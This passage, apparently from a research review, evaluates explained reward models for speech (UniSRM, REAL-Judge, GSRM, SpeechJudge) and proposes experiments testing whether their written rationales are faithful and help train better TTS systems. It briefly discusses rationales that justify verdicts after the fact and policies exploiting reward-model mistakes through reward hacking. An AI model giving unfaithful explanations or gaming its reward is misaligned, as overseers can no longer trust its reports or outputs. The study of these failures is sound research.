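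The dialogue test has 126 items, so one item is worth 0.8 points. UniSRM beats the accuracy-only version by eight items and WER by six. WER does surprisingly well for a measure that ignores the conversation, probably because many of the worse candidates say the wrong words. If the three kinds of fault are equally common, a program that always detects wrong words and guesses on the remaining third would be right 83% of the time, close to WER's 84.10%. The test may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model judges emotion or context.

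Human ratings from outside the benchmark are more independent evidence. UniSRM's scores correlated at 0.498 with listeners' ratings on BVCC, a collection of synthetic speech, compared with 0.342 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. On the cleaned version of SOMOS, which Wang and colleagues describe as entirely unseen in training, the correlations were 0.261 for UniSRM and 0.250 for Gemini. UniSRM evidently learned more than how to imitate Gemini, but its advantage on unfamiliar speech was small. These tests measure only the scores, so they can't show whether the reasons are sound.

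### Tying each claim to a moment in the audio

Song and colleagues designed REAL because a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the claims in the explanation are true. They also cite research on text models in which the written reasoning justified a conclusion after the fact. In REAL, every observation has to specify a stretch of audio, what happens there, which dimension it affects and how it bears on the verdict. To give an invented example, an observation might be that clip A pauses for 0.4 seconds inside a word, starting at 1.8 seconds, which breaks the rhythm, so clip B is better.

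Two audio models and a text model together produced the training reports. Song and colleagues used the human preference only to discard reports whose verdict disagreed with it, so no model had to argue for a known answer. This process has fewer built-in conclusions than GSRM's or SageLM's.

The surviving reports can still contain false claims, because the filter is the same kind that Song and colleagues criticise. The two audio models may make the same mistakes, and when they disagree, the text model has no access to the audio to check which is right. Combining the models also made the verdicts only slightly more accurate. The combined system was right on 80.92% of the 400 older pairs, compared with 79.82% for the better audio model alone, a difference of about four pairs.

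REAL-Judge also had only a small lead over the better of SpeechJudge and UniSRM, about six of the 400 older pairs and four of the 207 newer ones. The texts were all Chinese, whereas UniSRM was trained on English speech to compare readings of a text. Results also varied by type of text, and on stories UniSRM was right more often than REAL-Judge (63.64% of the time against 55.52%).

No experiment isolates the effect of the time references in the reports. Song and colleagues tested REAL-Judge without time markers in the audio, but they didn't train a model on the same reports without the cited times. They also didn't measure how often REAL-Judge's descriptions of the cited moments are accurate.

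Such a measurement would be easy to make, which is the main advantage of REAL's format. Listeners could hear the cited half-second and a random half-second from the same clip, without knowing which is which, and say which one contains the fault. If they pick the cited one no more than half the time, the claims locate faults no better than chance. A comment like "slightly unnatural rhythm" can't be tested this way because it doesn't specify where to listen. A good result would show that the claims are accurate, but not that the verdict was based on them.

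### Testing for faithfulness

To find out what determined a verdict, an experimenter has to change the audio. The test could start with a clean recording and add two faults of known kind and position, such as a half-second pause inside a word and a click in a later word. The reward model scores the result and gives its reasons. The experimenter then removes each fault in turn and has the model score the clip again. If the rationale cites only one of the faults, its faithfulness on this clip is

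F = (change in score without the cited fault) − (change in score without the other fault)

Suppose the clip gets 3.0, and the rationale cites the pause as the reason. If removing the pause raises the score to 3.8 and removing the click raises it only to 3.1, F is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the rationale identified the right cause. If the two results are reversed, F is −0.7. In that case the click lowered the score, and the pause, though real, had little effect. Generative reward models sample their words, so each version of the clip would need several judgments, and F would also have to be averaged over many clips. Asonitis and colleagues' method of altering clean recordings in known ways could supply the clips.

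The same approach can reveal influences missing from the rationale. The experimenter could change the loudness, average pitch or order of presentation while leaving everything cited in the rationale unchanged. If the verdict changes more often than it does when the same judgment is repeated, something other than the stated reasons influenced it.

Editing the rationale instead tests whether the score depends on what the model wrote. With GSRM or UniSRM, an experimenter could replace "uneven pacing" with "steady pacing" partway through the text and let the model continue from there. If the score stays the same, the model didn't use that sentence to reach it. The sentence might still be a faithful report, because the pacing could have affected the sentence and the score separately. If the score changes, the text did influence it, but the original sentence may have been false. If SageLM does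 give its verdict first, editing its explanation could not change the verdict.

None of the four papers reports a test of this kind. Shen and colleagues came closest when they retrained GSRM without pitch information, which lowered its correlation with listeners' judgments. Pitch information in the training texts therefore made GSRM more accurate on average. But if GSRM's output lists the pitch of a particular vowel as a fault, the experiment can't tell us whether a better delivery of that vowel would have earned a higher score.

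## Do explained rewards train better speech models

A reward model that judges speech well won't necessarily train a better speech model. Song and colleagues used REAL-Judge to estimate how often each of four TTS systems wins its comparisons, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the annotators' win rates. On single pairs, however, REAL-Judge chose the annotators' favourite only about 65% of the time. Many errors cancel out in an average over a whole system, but fewer can cancel out in GRPO, which learns from a few clips of one prompt. The policy also changes during training and may start to produce speech unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

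The direct test is to train a speech model on the reward and have people listen to its output. Researchers have done this with GSRM, SpeechJudge and the sentiment-based reward for audio-visual speech enhancement, but the papers on UniSRM and REAL-Judge report no such test. What each experiment can show depends mainly on what the trained model was compared with.

### Compared with the model before training

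Shen and colleagues used GSRM to train a spoken assistant at Meta that can listen and speak at the same time. Voice actors recorded 9,200 prompts about intelligence, steerability or emotional well-being. The assistant generated four replies to each prompt, and GSRM rated their delivery as well as how simple and colloquial the wording was. The reward was the equally weighted average of these ratings. GRPO ran for up to 2,000 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.01.

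Equal weights may have distorted how the reward treated mispronunciation. In the human ratings used to train GSRM, 1 means that a mispronunciation is present, 2 that there is none and 3 that the rater is not sure. If the program averaged these codes unchanged, a reply that left the rater unsure would score higher than a correct one, and a clear mistake would lower the rating by only one point, while ratings of the other aspects can vary by four. Shen and colleagues describe all the ratings in the reward as five-point scales, so they may have converted the codes, but they don't explain how.

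For the evaluation, volunteers recorded their own questions, and the trained and original assistants both replied to 50 of them. Five people compared each pair of replies. Shen and colleagues removed outlying ratings and decided overall naturalness by majority vote.

| Quality | Trained model won | Original model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall naturalness | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| Tone | 74% | 18% | 8% |
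| Intonation | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Pacing | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The trained model won on naturalness for 41 prompts and lost for six, which is very unlikely to be chance. With 50 prompts, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 90%. A majority vote also makes a preference look stronger than it is for any one listener. If each rater independently chose the trained model 70% of the time, a majority of five would choose it for 84% of prompts.

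This is good evidence that GSRM can serve as a reward, because people heard the improvement, so it wasn't only in GSRM's own scores. It isn't evidence that the written reasons helped, because Shen and colleagues didn't train an assistant with an unexplained reward for comparison, although they had already built a suitable one, the direct scorer. The direct scorer agreed less well with listeners and so might train a worse assistant, but a weaker reward can still produce a large improvement if the original model has obvious faults.

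Some of the gain may also come from word choice. The reward favoured colloquial wording, and a rater may find "yeah, sure" more human than "certainly", even in the same voice. The wording score covered simplicity but not relevance, and Shen and colleagues don't report whether the replies stayed as accurate and useful as before.

### Compared with an unexplained score

Only Chen and colleagues trained one speech model twice, once on a reward with a written description and once on a reward without one. Their audio-visual model came already trained from the organisers of AVSEC-4, a speech enhancement contest. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as follows:

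1. The model computes a mask, a set of numbers that determine how much of each part of the encoded sound to keep. A program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the mask, so that the same recording can lead to different outputs.
2. SALMONN describes the output in response to the request "Give me an assessment of the quality of this speech sample." BERT, a text model, supplies the sentiment rating, and the reward is the improvement over the original model's rating.
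3. PPO adjusts the model, with a clipping range of 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.0001. There is no value model, because the reward is already relative to the original model.
4. In the same update, supervised training continues. It pulls the output towards the clean recording, using a measure called the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio (SI-SNR).

The total loss is

L = L_PPO + γ × L_SI-SNR

with γ = 1. In the comparison run, the DNSMOS score replaced the description and its sentiment rating, and every other setting stayed the same.

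The test set has 3,180 scenes. In the noisiest, at −18 decibels, the noise has about 63 times the power of the speech. The table shows the results on five automatic measures, and higher scores are better on all of them. PESQ estimates perceived quality and STOI estimates intelligibility, both by comparison with the clean recording. VQscore also estimates quality.

| Version | PESQ | STOI | NISQA | VQscore | SpeechBERTScore |
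|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recording | 1.08 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Original model | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Trained with DNSMOS | 1.24 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Trained with descriptions | 1.25 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The description reward beats the DNSMOS reward by 0.14 on NISQA and either beats it by 0.01 or ties it on every other measure. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a lead of 0.01 could easily come from random variation in training. The sound also remained poor on the 1-to-5 scale of ratings that NISQA predicts.

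The listening test gave a clearer result. Twenty-one people compared ten recordings from each pair of systems, which makes 210 judgments per pair if everyone rated every recording. They preferred the description-trained model to the original in 96.7% of cases and to the DNSMOS-trained model in 67.6%. The second figure would have a margin of error of about six points if the judgments were independent, but they all concern the same ten recordings, and a different ten might have produced a higher or lower figure.

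The 96.7% also includes the effect of more supervised training, because the SI-SNR loss stayed active throughout. No run continued with that loss alone to isolate this effect. The DNSMOS run achieved 0.04 of the 0.05-point gain in PESQ and 0.09 of the 0.10-point gain in STOI, so most of the improvement on these measures did not depend on descriptions.

The lead over DNSMOS could have causes other than the written text. SALMONN and DNSMOS are different networks with different training, and SALMONN may simply be better at detecting the faults that bothered listeners. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by having SALMONN give a number directly, without a description. DNSMOS is also a weak baseline. In the earlier speech enhancement study that measured Elo ratings, training on DNSMOS alone made the model worse.

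The two rewards may also have differed in strength. Identical settings would make them equally strong under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, but this version of PPO uses the reward without rescaling it. In a published example, the sentiment rating was 1.79 points higher for the enhanced recording than for the noisy one. If DNSMOS typically rose by only 0.2 points where the sentiment rating rose by 1.8, the DNSMOS reward would have a ninth of the influence, while the supervised loss would be equally strong in both runs. Chen and colleagues don't report how much either reward varied. Rescaling both to the same spread would have removed this doubt.

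Even a clean win here would say little about prosody, which the recording already contains.

### Compared with preference labels

Zhang and colleagues used SpeechJudge to train a text-to-speech system, which is closer to the problem that *UniSRM* describes. They built a new system for the purpose, Qwen2.5-0.5B-TTS, so none of its clips had been in SpeechJudge's training data. They then trained it with DPO in four ways:

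- on INTP, an existing collection of clip pairs with labels for intelligibility
- on the human preferences that SpeechJudge itself had learned from
- on the INTP pairs again, but with new labels from SpeechJudge (offline)
- on pairs that the system generated during training, with SpeechJudge choosing the winners (online)

In the table, text accuracy is the share of clips in which the voice reads the text correctly. Naturalness is the average rating in direct comparisons with the untrained system, so 0 means no difference. The last two columns show how often listeners thought the voice sounded more like the reference speaker than the untrained system's voice did, and how often they thought it sounded less like the reference speaker.

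| Training | Text accuracy | Naturalness | Voice closer | Voice further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0 | – | – |
| INTP labels | 87% | 0.18 ± 0.07 | 24.3% | 32.9% |
| Human preferences | 91% | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 33.8% | 25.4% |
| SpeechJudge, offline | 91% | 0.21 ± 0.12 | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| SpeechJudge, online | 90% | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 33.3% | 25.0% |

All four methods made the speech more natural. The two that used SpeechJudge have the highest averages, but the differences between methods are smaller than the uncertainty. Online training with SpeechJudge scored 0.09 higher than training on human preferences, and if the ± values are independent 95% margins, the margin on that difference is about 0.12.

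The two runs on INTP pairs are the cleanest comparison because only the labels differed. The run with SpeechJudge's labels scored 0.03 higher in naturalness, well within the margin of error, and four points higher in text accuracy. It is surprising that labels for naturalness improved accuracy more than labels for intelligibility did, and Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error for accuracy.

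None of these runs tests whether the rationale helps, since DPO uses only the verdict. Zhang and colleagues had trained a scalar model on the same human preferences, which would have been the obvious baseline, but they never used it to train the TTS system.

SpeechJudge compared its explained reward model with a scalar one at selecting clips, which involves no training. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B generated 100 clips of each difficult text, each reward model selected the one it rated best, and listeners compared that clip with a random one from the same 100. The explained model's selections won 43.0% of the time and lost 30.2%, while the scalar model's won 39.5% and lost 32.5%. Listeners did not compare the two models' selections with each other, so the 3.5-point difference in win rate is indirect evidence. Selection also tests a reward model less severely than training does, because the generator doesn't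 change and so can't learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues found such mistakes in SpeechJudge. It can give too much weight to clean sound when one clip is clean but robotic and the other is slightly noisy but lively, and too little weight to prosody that suits the style. A TTS system trained for long enough on these verdicts might become cleaner and flatter. The published ratings cover only the finished systems, so they can't show whether naturalness had already peaked and begun to fall during training.

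### What written judgments cost

A reward model that writes its reasons has to generate hundreds of words for each judgment. Wang and colleagues report that UniSRM takes 8.98 seconds per iteration and about 20 GB of graphics memory, similar to SpeechJudge on the same hardware. They don't define an iteration, but it is presumably one judgment. They describe metrics such as WER and UTMOS as "substantially faster", without giving times. Training UniSRM took about 31 GPU-hours for the supervised stage and 480 for GRPO.

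Judging each reply repeatedly multiplies the computing time. The table shows the workload at eight and 20 judgments per reply, the two figures that Shen and colleagues give for GSRM. GSRM's speed is not public, so the times are estimates based on the speed of UniSRM, which has the same base model, and on the assumption that one GPU handles one judgment at a time.

| | Eight per reply | Twenty per reply |
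|---|---|---|
| Judgments per prompt (four replies) | 32 | 80 |
| Time per prompt | 4.8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Judgments for all 9,200 prompts, once | 294,400 | 736,000 |
| GPU-hours for all prompts, once | 734 | 1,836 |
| Judgments in 2,000 steps of 320 replies | 5.1 million | 12.8 million |

The last row assumes that the batch size of 320 counts replies. If it counts prompts, the numbers are four times as large. A GPU can process many judgments in parallel, so the real times were probably much shorter. But GSRM comments on every sentence of a conversation and may write more than UniSRM.

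A reward model that compares pairs needs six comparisons to cover a group of four replies, or 12 if it judges each pair in both orders. At UniSRM's speed, that takes about 54 or 108 seconds per prompt, not counting any repeated sampling.

The direct scorer processes the same audio but outputs only a few numbers. A developer could use the time saved for larger groups or more prompts, and either might improve the policy more than the rationales would.

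Human judgments are expensive too. Zhang and colleagues put the market value of SpeechJudge's annotations at over 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). With 99,000 pairs and an average of 2.49 annotations each, this comes to roughly 28 cents per annotation. SpeechJudge was trained on these annotations, so it doesn't avoid their cost, but it can then label any number of new clips, which online training requires.

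### A controlled test

To isolate the effect of rationales, a researcher would train copies of one speech model on rewards that differ only in whether they come with a rationale. Two reward models are enough for three versions of the experiment. Both start from the same base model and learn from the same recordings and human ratings, but only one also learns from written rationales. Half of that model's training examples give a score with no rationale, so that it can later score clips with or without writing a rationale first.

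| Version | Reward model learned from | Output during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ratings and rationales | Rationale, then score |
| B | Ratings and rationales | Score only |
| C | Ratings only | Score only |

If A trains a better speech model than B, writing the reasons helps. If B does better than C, the reward model benefited from learning to explain, whether or not it writes explanations later. The distinction matters because B takes no more compute to run than C. Comparing GSRM with the direct scorer doesn't separate the two effects.

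The three versions need the same prompts, the same group size and the same number of judgments per reply, for example eight. Otherwise, averaging could give A an advantage that has nothing to do with its reasons. Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds to show how much results vary by chance. The scalar reward model should be well trained, because beating a carelessly trained one would prove little about the value of reasons. Wang, Gao and colleagues, for example, improved an emotional TTS system by regularising a classifier that gives no reasons.

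Listeners who did not rate the reward models' training data would then compare the speech models directly on unseen prompts, without knowing which is which. They should do this at several stages, such as after 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps. One reward might improve the speech quickly and then cause reward hacking, while another improves it slowly but steadily, and a single test at the end would miss this. The researcher should also record the KL divergence from the original model at each stage. If A has drifted twice as far as C after 500 steps, comparing them at equal drift would show whether A's reward is better or only changes the model faster.

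The listening test has to be larger than the existing ones. This table shows roughly how many prompts it needs for an 80% chance of detecting a preference, assuming one verdict per prompt and no ties.

| True preference | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 70% to 30% | 47 |
| 60% to 40% | 194 |
| 55% to 45% | 782 |

The 50 prompts in GSRM's evaluation were enough to show a large improvement over the original model, but the difference between two decent rewards is likely to be smaller. With 782 prompts, four stages and five listeners per prompt, comparing two runs would take 15,640 judgments. At SpeechJudge's rate of 28 cents per judgment, this would cost about $4,400.

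A listening test can't measure whether rationales help developers, because the training algorithm doesn't use them. The researcher could instead give a reward model a hidden fault, such as a preference for long pauses, and use that model to train a policy. Two groups of developers would follow the run with access to the audio and the scores, but only one group would also see the rationales. The researcher would measure how soon each group notices the fault. The fault should come from retraining the reward model on altered ratings. If the researcher instead added points for pauses after each judgment, the rationales couldn't reflect that change.
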